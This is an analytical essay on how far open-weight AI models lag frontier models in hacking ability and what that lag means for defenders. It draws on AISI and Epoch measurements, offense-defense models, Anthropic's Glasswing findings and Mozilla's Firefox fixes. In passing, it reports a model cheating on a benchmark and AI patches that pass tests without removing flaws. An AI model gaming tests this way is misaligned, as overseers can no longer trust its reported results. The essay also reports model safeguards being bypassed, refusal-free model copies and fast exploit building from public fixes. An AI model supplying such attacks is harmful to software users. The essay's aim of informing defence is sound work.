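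The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. AISI built new simulated networks with stronger security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model finished the hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and published the weights in November, about five months after. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models have become better at hacking.

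### Effort, cheating and hidden models

A model's test score depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate how long a task each model can manage, measured by the time a person would need. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. The same study put open-weight models 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

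The wording of a prompt can change a model's test score. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A criminal group could spend weeks adapting a downloaded model to a single purpose.

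Low prices let attackers make more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where repeated attempts can make up for lower skill, a test that gives each model the same number of attempts overstates the disadvantage of using the cheaper model.

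Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Irregular's tests of that model. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would count answers obtained by cheating as successes, although they are poor evidence that the model could do the same job in a real attack.

The published lag compares raw abilities, because CAISI and AISI tested American models without the filters that customers normally face. A criminal with an ordinary account gets less out of a closed model than these scores suggest. By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused to help on a sample of ten exploit tasks, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. For someone with bad intentions, a downloaded model that is months behind may already be the most useful one available.

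None of these measurements covers closed models that developers haven't released, which is one reason Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. The hidden months help protect people only if defenders can use the model during them. If a developer tests a model in-house for three months and gives defenders no access, the true gap between the frontier and the diffused level is three months longer than measured, but defenders gain no time. A bank's security team should therefore count its time to prepare from the day it gets access to a closed model until the day an equally good model can be downloaded.

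All of these figures also describe the past. They show the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models have matched, and the latest closed models may take more or less time to match. Researchers can't measure that lag until open-weight models catch up. AISI's July estimate has held up so far, but that covers only a few months.

### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few people can run it at home. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, which saves computing power, but the computer must still hold all of them in fast memory. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, which is about a quarter the size of Kimi K3.

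Smaller models give a better idea of what one person can run privately. In August 2025, Epoch looked at models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming card costing under $2,500, which it took to mean models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 70 times larger than that limit. According to the copy of Epoch's analysis in the Longterm Wiki, the small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

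More recent scores suggest that a year is still about right. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B, which can run on a gaming card, scored 145.0 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Closed models had passed that level in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3. The best open-weight model at the time of Qwen's score, GLM-5.1, scored 150.9, and the best closed model scored 158.6. Someone with a gaming card was therefore about 6 points behind a group that could run the largest open-weight models, and nearly 14 behind the frontier.

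Downloadable models lag the frontier by four to seven months for anyone who can rent a suitable server or find a host that asks no questions, and by about a year for someone who has to run everything on one machine at home. Renting has also become more affordable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the price of using a model with a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

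### If the lag stays constant

Suppose that the frontier rises by 2 points a month and open-weight models always follow four months later. The gap is then:

gap in points = speed of the frontier × lag = 2 × 4 = 8

This matches Epoch's two averages for early 2026, but 2 points a month is a round number for illustration. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Much of the mismatch comes from Epoch's lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Its stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which is closer to that estimate.

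Now suppose that the frontier doubles its speed to 4 points a month while the lag stays at four months. The table starts with the frontier at 100 on the day it speeds up:

| Months later | Frontier | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 108 | 96 | 12 |
| 4 | 116 | 100 | 16 |
| 8 | 132 | 116 | 16 |
| 12 | 148 | 132 | 16 |

For the first four months, open-weight models are still catching up with closed models from before the change, so they improve at the old speed and the gap widens from 8 points to 16. After that, they also gain 4 points a month, twice as fast as before. Defenders who use frontier models now have twice the lead in points but no extra time, because each new capability can still be downloaded four months after it first appears.

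Defenders may have less time to prepare when the frontier advances faster. If a dangerous capability appears at 120 points, the frontier would reach it in ten months at the old speed, and open-weight models would reach it in fourteen. At double that speed, the frontier would reach it in five months and open-weight models in nine. A health agency that began preparing today would have nine months instead of fourteen, even though open-weight models would still be four months behind.

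## How much more capable than the attacker must a defender be?

No fixed lead in capability over the attacker makes a defender safe. Some defenses need no lead. For example, a backup generator can keep a hospital running whichever AI model planned the power cut. Where defenders do need a lead, its size depends mostly on how fast they can act and how many weak points they have to cover.

### Finishing before the capability spreads

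Let D be the time it takes to build a defence and put it in place everywhere that needs it. L is the lag, and W is the warning time before the first closed model with the capability. The defence is ready in time if

D ≤ L + W

The right-hand side is Toner's adaptation buffer.

Here are two invented cases, with all times in months:

| | Hospital devices | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Lag (L) | 12 | 3 |
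| Warning (W) | 3 | 1 |
| Time available (L + W) | 15 | 4 |
| Finding and fixing the flaws | 2 | 1 |
| Installing the fixes | 18 | 1 |
| Total time needed (D) | 20 | 2 |
| Result | 5 months late | 2 months to spare |

The hospitals' model is a year ahead of the attackers', but an engineer has to visit every device to install a fix. Even a model that produced a fix for every flaw in a day would save the hospitals only two months. The online service's model is three months ahead, but the service succeeds because it controls its own servers.

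Warning helps only with work that can start before the new model exists. A hospital can list its devices and train its staff early, but it cannot use the new model to search for flaws until that model is built. If a defence needs the frontier model from the start, all of D has to fit into L minus any months the hospital waits for access.

Missing the deadline need not mean total failure. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of the contest between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. In their model, an attack does less damage as more users install the fix:

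damage = d × (1 − ρ × t)

Here d is the damage to an unprotected population, ρ is the share of users who install the fix in each period, and t is the time since its release. Damage reaches zero once everyone has the fix. Suppose a software company releases a fix after three months, a tenth of users install it each month, and attackers get the capability after eight months. Half the users are protected by then. A better model that halved the time needed to write the fix would raise that share to 65%, and doubling the installation rate instead would raise it to 100%.

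Attackers may also need more time than L. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between release dates, the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute for a closed model, and the time anyone needs to turn access into a working attack or defence. A defender who meets the condition D ≤ L + W therefore has some extra safety, at least against attackers who rely on open-weight models.

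### Fewer steps for the attacker

A defender usually has to complete more stages than an attacker. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, an attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and release it, then wait for users to install it. Each attempt at a stage takes one round and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model, except that releasing a finished fix always succeeds.

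If every uncertain stage has a 50% chance of success per round, each takes two rounds on average, so the attacker is ready after four rounds and the defender releases a fix after seven. If both sides have a perfect model, the attacker needs two rounds and the defender four, so the defender is still behind. If only the defender has a perfect model, both need four rounds, and users still have to install the fix.

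Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's safety depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, and that giving both the same better model can make the defender worse off. Giving it to defenders first opens a gap, while releasing it to everyone or to nobody does not. They set the probabilities using estimates from a panel of language models, and they assumed that the defender can see all of the attacker's progress, which favours the defender. Their results are therefore better evidence that early access helps than of how many months of it a defender needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance between attack and defence depends partly on access decisions like these, research funding and deployment standards.

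### Covering every weak point

An attacker can often succeed by finding one gap, while a defender has to close them all. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that AI makes this asymmetry worse. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they saved their most careful work for valuable targets. AI agents let attackers make tailored attempts on thousands of neglected systems and still profit when most attempts fail. If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $5,000, an attacker breaks even with one success in 5,000 attempts.

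Many organisations that lag behind in security may have escaped attack so far because attackers lacked the time. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies such organisations, there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. More capacity for attackers would end that protection, even if their models were no better than the defenders'.

But a single gap is often not enough, because the attacker may have to pass several layers of defence without setting off an alarm. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a small change in the relative speed of detection can offset a very large change in the number of attacks. Suppose a network has ten layers and an attacker gets past each one undetected half the time. One attack in 1,024 gets through all ten, so 1,000 attacks have a 62% chance of at least one success.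 If faster detection cuts the attacker's chance of passing each layer from 50% to 40%, the chance of at least one success falls to 10%. The attacker would then need over nine times as many attacks to get back to 62%.

Defenders can gain that speed without a better model by slowing the attacker down, for example by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid triggering an alert. So the need to cover every weak point is a much bigger disadvantage for defenders with many separate, thinly protected systems than for a single organisation with good internal barriers.

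### Rules that bind only the defender

Defenders also have to keep their systems running while they protect them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters with 23 matches between teams of AI agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own machine and break into an identical one. The defending agents had full control of their machine, while the attacking agents started with only their target's address.

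Defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, and attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. But defenders fixed a flaw without interrupting the service in only 23.9% of cases, and did so while also keeping the attacker out in 15.2%. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' success rate. The 15.2% figure probably makes the defenders look too weak, because attackers failed to enter about 72% of the machines, whether or not anyone had fixed them. Still, a hospital cannot switch off its records system to make it safe, so its advantage over an equally capable attacker may be closer to what the two lower rates suggest than to what the 54.3% figure suggests.

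The law also limits defenders more than attackers. A lawful guardian cannot repair a stranger's computer without permission, even if it knows that an attacker is about to take over the machine, while a criminal can break into other people's computers, use stolen money and hide copies of a model on other people's servers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He doubted that well-behaved AGIs would be enough to stop a rogue one, partly because the people in charge of them would mostly respect laws and norms and might not allow drastic action.

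Lawful defenders also have advantages, including money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. The legal limits matter little to a company protecting its own servers, but they matter most when the danger comes through systems whose owners cannot or will not act. In those cases, a better model helps only if someone also gives the defender permission to use it.

### One lost domain

Some writers on AI takeover go further with what they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. Excellent computer security would not make up for having no defence against an engineered pathogen. In the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, several imperfect layers protect people because the holes in one layer rarely line up with those in the next. These writers reply that layers do not help against an attacker who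 can go around all of them.

The theorem is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether success in any single domain really is enough for an attacker. An ordinary cyberattack usually isn't enough, because a society can lose its hospital computers for a week and recover. A pathogen that spreads before anyone notices is a more plausible case. Defenders in such a domain could need a very large lead, and in the worst case no lead would be enough.

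### What happens as both sides invest more

Better AI helps both sides find more flaws, and the effect on safety can change direction along the way. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked out why before the current generation of AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, start with a system that has N flaws. The attacker finds a of them and the defender finds d, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it:

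secret flaws = a × (N − d) / N

With ten flaws, the attacker can expect the following numbers of secret flaws:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Defender finds as many | Defender finds twice as many, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As attacker and defender increase their investment equally, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further investment helps the defender, who has found so many that few remain known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

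Finding twice as many flaws as the attacker barely helps the defender in the first row but wins outright in the third, because the value of a relative lead depends on how close the defender is to finding every flaw. Larger systems require a larger lead. If the defender always finds r times as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker's best result over the whole range is N / 4r. With 1,000 flaws and equal sides, that is 250. To reduce it to one, the defender would have to find 250 times as many flaws as the attacker.

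Garfinkel and Dafoe use the same reasoning for invasions. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications, because they did not extend along the Belgian border. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. The pattern follows whenever four conditions hold:

- The defender can stop an attack at any point it fully covers.
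- With enough investment, it can cover every point.
- With less investment, it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails only if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, since defenders cannot fill the sky with interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its missile and a ship fires one at each, then on average two out of ten missiles get through, and twenty out of a hundred. Firing two at each missile cuts the twenty to four, but more missiles still get through as both sides fire more. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research.

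Their software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it. The second assumption explains why they are more hopeful than Landolt and colleagues about the case where both sides have equally good tools. Finding every flaw leaves attackers with nothing to exploit only if the fixes reach users quickly, so the defender's eventual advantage depends on D being short. Defenders could benefit earlier than the model predicts if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe think possible, because a defender's search would then cover more of what an attacker would find.

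### Many cheap models, or more copies

Some security specialists think defenders can protect themselves without the best model. Fort, chief scientist of the security company Aisle, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a defender can run cheap models over all of its code but has to guess where to use an expensive one. He gave eight small or cheap models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and all eight spotted it. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw.

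Those models had less to do than Mythos Preview, because Fort had already selected the relevant code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test by another security company, Semgrep, which pointed several models to the right files but gave no hints. None found either flaw. Cheap models can also raise false alarms. When Fort showed six of them the code with the first flaw repaired, only one recognised in all three attempts that it was safe.

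Repeated attempts can make up for less skill only if the weaker model has some chance of success. A model that finds a certain flaw 10% of the time has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in 30 independent attempts. Someone also has to check the results. If a cheap model produces 1,000 reports, of which 20 are real, and a strong one produces 50, of which 25 are real, an engineer who spends an hour on each report will need 1,000 hours for the first batch and 50 for the second. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the total cost of the whole process at a fixed level of quality. It describes open-weight models as useful for single stages, such as sorting reports or drafting fixes.

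A well-designed system can beat a stronger model used alone. Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Aisle combines closed models with open ones that it has trained further, so the result is better evidence for careful engineering than for cheap models. Aisle also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells this kind of system. Attackers can download the same cheap models, so if those are enough to find serious flaws, neither side needs a frontier model.

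The argument that defenders can run more copies has a similar limit. Suppose defenders run 100 copies of a model for every one the attacker runs, but have to divide them among 1,000 organisations. Each organisation gets a tenth of a copy, while the attacker can use a whole copy against any of them. Extra copies help most with software that everyone shares, where one fix can protect all 1,000 organisations, and least with systems that each organisation has set up in its own way.

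### Protection without advanced AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts protective measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful act harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds. For a company targeted by criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails to its staff, avoidance could mean making employees' contact details harder to find. Defence could mean letting only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy could mean keeping some false documents on the company's servers, so that a thief cannot be sure what the stolen files are worth.

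None of these measures requires a better model than the attacker's, and most can start long before a dangerous model appears. Remedies are also a partial answer to the single domain argument, because a successful attack does not have to end in catastrophe. For example, cities can practise restarting the power grid, and hospitals can keep generators.

The security experts whom Axios interviewed also put basics first, such as controlling who has access to what and fixing known flaws promptly. But simple measures can be slow to spread. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists poor awareness, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination as reasons societies may not adapt in time. Smaller companies often lack the money and staff for even the basics. For measures like these, shortening D helps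 more than increasing L.

### Does a guardian need the attacker's skills?

A defender might need to be only slightly more capable than the attacker and still need all of the attacker's abilities. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that a guardian protecting humanity indefinitely from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would need broadly all the capabilities that make such AI dangerous. One reason it gives is that hackers and security specialists both have to understand how software works and search for weak points. Another is that even a very unequal war contains small fights in which both sides need the same skills.

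The thesis is about kinds of ability, and its author accepts that a defender may need more or less of each than the attacker has. The author also suspects that the thesis is too strong as stated, and offers an exception. A defender has to rule out every weakness, since an attacker needs to find only one, but the defender can sometimes do this without looking for them one by one. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematical proof to show that a program is free of a whole class of flaws, which takes a different skill from hacking.

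Zhuo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cybersecurity, that defenders have to build AI agents that can attack. They propose confining these agents to audited test environments and using the findings to train other agents that can only defend. This makes sense where defence means finding flaws before somebody else does, but a backup generator or an offline copy of patient records doesn't depend on such agents. Over a longer period, the need for them becomes harder to avoid, because a future attacker may be able to disable the generator too, and defenders will have to work out how before that happens.

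## In cybersecurity, do defenders finish before the capability spreads?

Some defenders finished before the capability spread in 2026, but many did not. The year was the first real test of whether defenders can use a lead over widely available AI to protect software. In April, Anthropic gave a group of software makers and security teams an AI model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them. By the end of August, anyone could download a model with similar skills. The makers of the Firefox browser used the time to fix several hundred flaws. Volunteers who maintain other widely used programs had fixed fewer than a fifth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

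### A head start of under five months

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It gave access to about 50 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, through its Project Glasswing programme. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all severities, including 400 serious ones.

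OpenAI announced a similar programme, Project Daybreak, in June. Both give defenders early access to strong models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic also publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, so outsiders can partly check its results.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 before the end of August. Donweb's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, soon followed. A September essay on jyn.dev estimates that the hardware to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000, and notes that other groups have published copies that no longer refuse harmful requests.

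Defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open-weight model, near the lower end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Anthropic and some partners had a bit longer because they were using early versions of the model before April.

### How Mozilla used the time

In 2025, Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the April flaws in an initial search, and Mozilla fixed them all in one release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over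 the browser, because an attacker also has to get through other layers of protection.

Mozilla had prepared for this before it got Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic used an older model, Opus 4.6, to search nearly 6,000 of Firefox's code files and found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla's engineers then built their own system, in which a model has to prove that a suspected flaw is real by triggering it. The system also removes duplicates and passes each flaw to the engineers who can fix it. When Mythos Preview arrived, they only had to swap models. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

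Security researchers had previously found several ways around one of Firefox's protective barriers, and Mozilla had redesigned the part that made them possible. During the search, the models tried the same route many times and failed. This protection came from good design, so it did not depend on having a better model than the attacker.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win decisively, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and AI can help find them all. This is the later stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when each side finds most of the flaws and few remain known only to the attacker. Mozilla also reports that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found, which suggests that stronger models will not reveal entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla warns, however, that AI-written code could become too complex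 for people to understand, which would weaken the argument.

Firefox's developers had not found every vulnerability by November, when EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported on a search with a newer OpenAI model. Even if they do find every vulnerability, they will have to keep searching, because a browser gains new code every few weeks.

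### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Much of the internet depends on open-source programs that volunteers maintain. Anthropic has searched more than 1,000 of these projects itself, and on its public dashboard Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for 2 November:

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
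| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so not all reports went through the same steps. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed about 12% of what it reported.

The security company VulnCheck gives a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. On those numbers, about 4% were fixed.

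The ledger misses many fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that the dashboard counts every fix that maintainers release, even if they never reply to the report, while VulnCheck relied on the ledger's narrower "fixed" label. The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 fixes, so by that count maintainers released about 200 more in the same two months.

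The ledger also leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release already outnumber the 217 in the ledger. Some of the reports are false alarms that need no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had published 34 of Anthropic's recent reports by early November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

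Other omissions make the results look better than they are. A fix counts as soon as maintainers release it, whether or not anyone installs it. The 12% also excludes tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has reviewed or reported. Both VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, and Anthropic, which sells the model, have an interest in the dispute.

By early September, just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had fixed 421 of the roughly 2,300 findings Anthropic had reported, or 18%. Even allowing for false alarms, most of the real flaws were probably still open when the model, which could help attackers find them, became free to download. The share fixed fell to 12% by November because Anthropic sent reports faster than maintainers could deal with them.

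### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 fixed flaws, out of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. Many of the other reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Checking the reports takes much of that time. Where the ledger gives both ratings, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If almost every report is marked urgent, a maintainer has to examine each one to find out which are. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its own capacity for human review is also a bottleneck. Its new scanner lets maintainers request a free search and sort the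 results themselves, which moves some of that work to them.

AI can both find flaws and draft fixes, but people still need to check the fixes. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a low success rate overall when asked to fix six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. Some fixes closed only one of several routes to the flaw, some passed the tests without removing the cause, and some changed how the program behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine flaws, but they show why a maintainer cannot simply accept a model's fix without checking it.

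Companies that fix their own code move faster. In May, Anthropic said that customers of its Claude Security tool had used Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explained that a company can assign its own staff to the work, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers. Careful reporting also helps. KIberblick, which runs a small project that searches for flaws, checks each finding and sends evidence with it, says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. However, it would take hundreds of projects of that size to work through Anthropic's list.

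A flaw waiting in a queue probably won't stay secret for long. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670, and Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Many of these flaws evidently had more than one finder. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals with similar models probably will too.

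### When a fix helps the attacker

A fix protects only the people who install it. It also reveals which part of the program was flawed, so attackers can study it and target users who have not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. In open-source projects, the gap often starts before the official update, because developers publish code changes as they make them.

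Defenders often used to have weeks to install a published fix before attackers could exploit the flaw. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws with published fixes. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested in June how much AI shortens that time. They gave several Claude models 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages.

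Mythos Preview built working attacks for eight of the 18 flaws in about 12 hours. The next best model, Opus 4.8, built two. Mythos Preview finished its quickest attack within an hour of starting, while Mozilla took 18 days to release the fix for that flaw after adding it to its public code. The median wait across all 18 fixes was 19 days. The tests covered only the JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other protections.

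Xiao and colleagues then tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public. It produced eight complete attacks at about $2,000 each. These would let an intruder who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely targets, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. Companies that use such ratings to decide which updates can wait may need to reconsider.

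In June this was a warning about a closed model, but by October an open-weight model could do something similar against the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tested GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The model produced working exploits for all six, at about $1,000 each. Visiting a prepared web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. None of the companies that hosted the model refused the work.

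The low price doesn't include the cost of the research that led to it. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about the same on Google's Chrome without success. For the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on later versions should be harder.

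Mozilla had already moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Firefox and Chrome now both ship weekly updates. Epoch AI's six versions came out under the faster cycle, so faster updates did not stop the attacks, but they do limit the damage. If an attacker needs two days to use a published fix, a user who waits 19 days for the update is exposed for 17 days, while one who waits seven days is exposed for five. Epoch AI also suggests that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is awkward for projects that do all their work in public.

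Early access for defenders can therefore backfire. Each time a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw, the update gives attackers a clue about it, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the update at greater risk than before.

### Finding, fixing and installing against the lag

Finding, fixing and installing together have to fit into the lag, about four to seven months for hacking skills, plus any useful warning.

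**Finding** flaws is the quickest part. Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws within about a month.

Fixing a flaw took about two weeks when someone did the work, but many flaws wait much longer. Maintainers of open-source projects released about 100 fixes a month in September and October. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November. If three quarters of Anthropic's unreviewed reports are false alarms, as with the curl reports Stenberg has assessed, about 2,000 real flaws would remain, and fixing them would still take more than a year and a half.

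**Installing** varies most in speed. Firefox downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart. Microsoft's automatic update service takes about a week to offer a fix to 90% of a company's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. Other organisations are far slower. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in October that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT teams often have to test an update first so that it doesn't crash their systems, and that many updates require downtime.

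Here is how those times might add up for two kinds of software. The single week for installing a browser update is an assumption, as is the three-week release time for the second program:

| | Browser that updates itself | Open-source program in a slow organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaw | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Write the fix | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Release the update | 1 to 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
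| Install it | 1 week | 13 weeks |
| Total | 6 to 8 weeks | 22 weeks |

The browser finishes well within four months. The slow organisation needs about five, so it finishes in time only if the lag is towards the longer end of the range and the maintainers start at once. A few weeks in Anthropic's queue or the maintainers' would make it late. Hospital equipment and factory control systems can take even longer, because their owners often have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period or for the manufacturer.

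The lag is the right deadline only for flaws that attackers have to find for themselves. Once a fix is public, attackers may need only a day or two to exploit the flaw, so what matters is whether users install the update sooner than that. Before August, an attacker without access to a leading closed model would have struggled to move so fast, but now a downloaded model can do it, at least against Firefox as it was in October. A fix is much safer if users install it before open-weight models catch up than if the maintainers release it afterwards. Very few organisations can install an update within 12 hours, except those that run their own online services.

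### Few attacks so far

There is little public sign of the wave of attacks that all of this might lead one to expect. Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. By early November, VulnCheck had counted 442 published flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using only two.

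Those 442 flaws were about 0.5% of the 93,450 that VulnCheck has counted in public records for 2026 so far. Attackers have rarely used the flaws that Anthropic found, but we can't infer from this how often they use the rest.

The total is also a poor measure of danger because software makers differ in what they publish. Mozilla used to group many flaws it found itself under a single record but now publishes a separate record for each, which raises the total even if the browser is no less safe.

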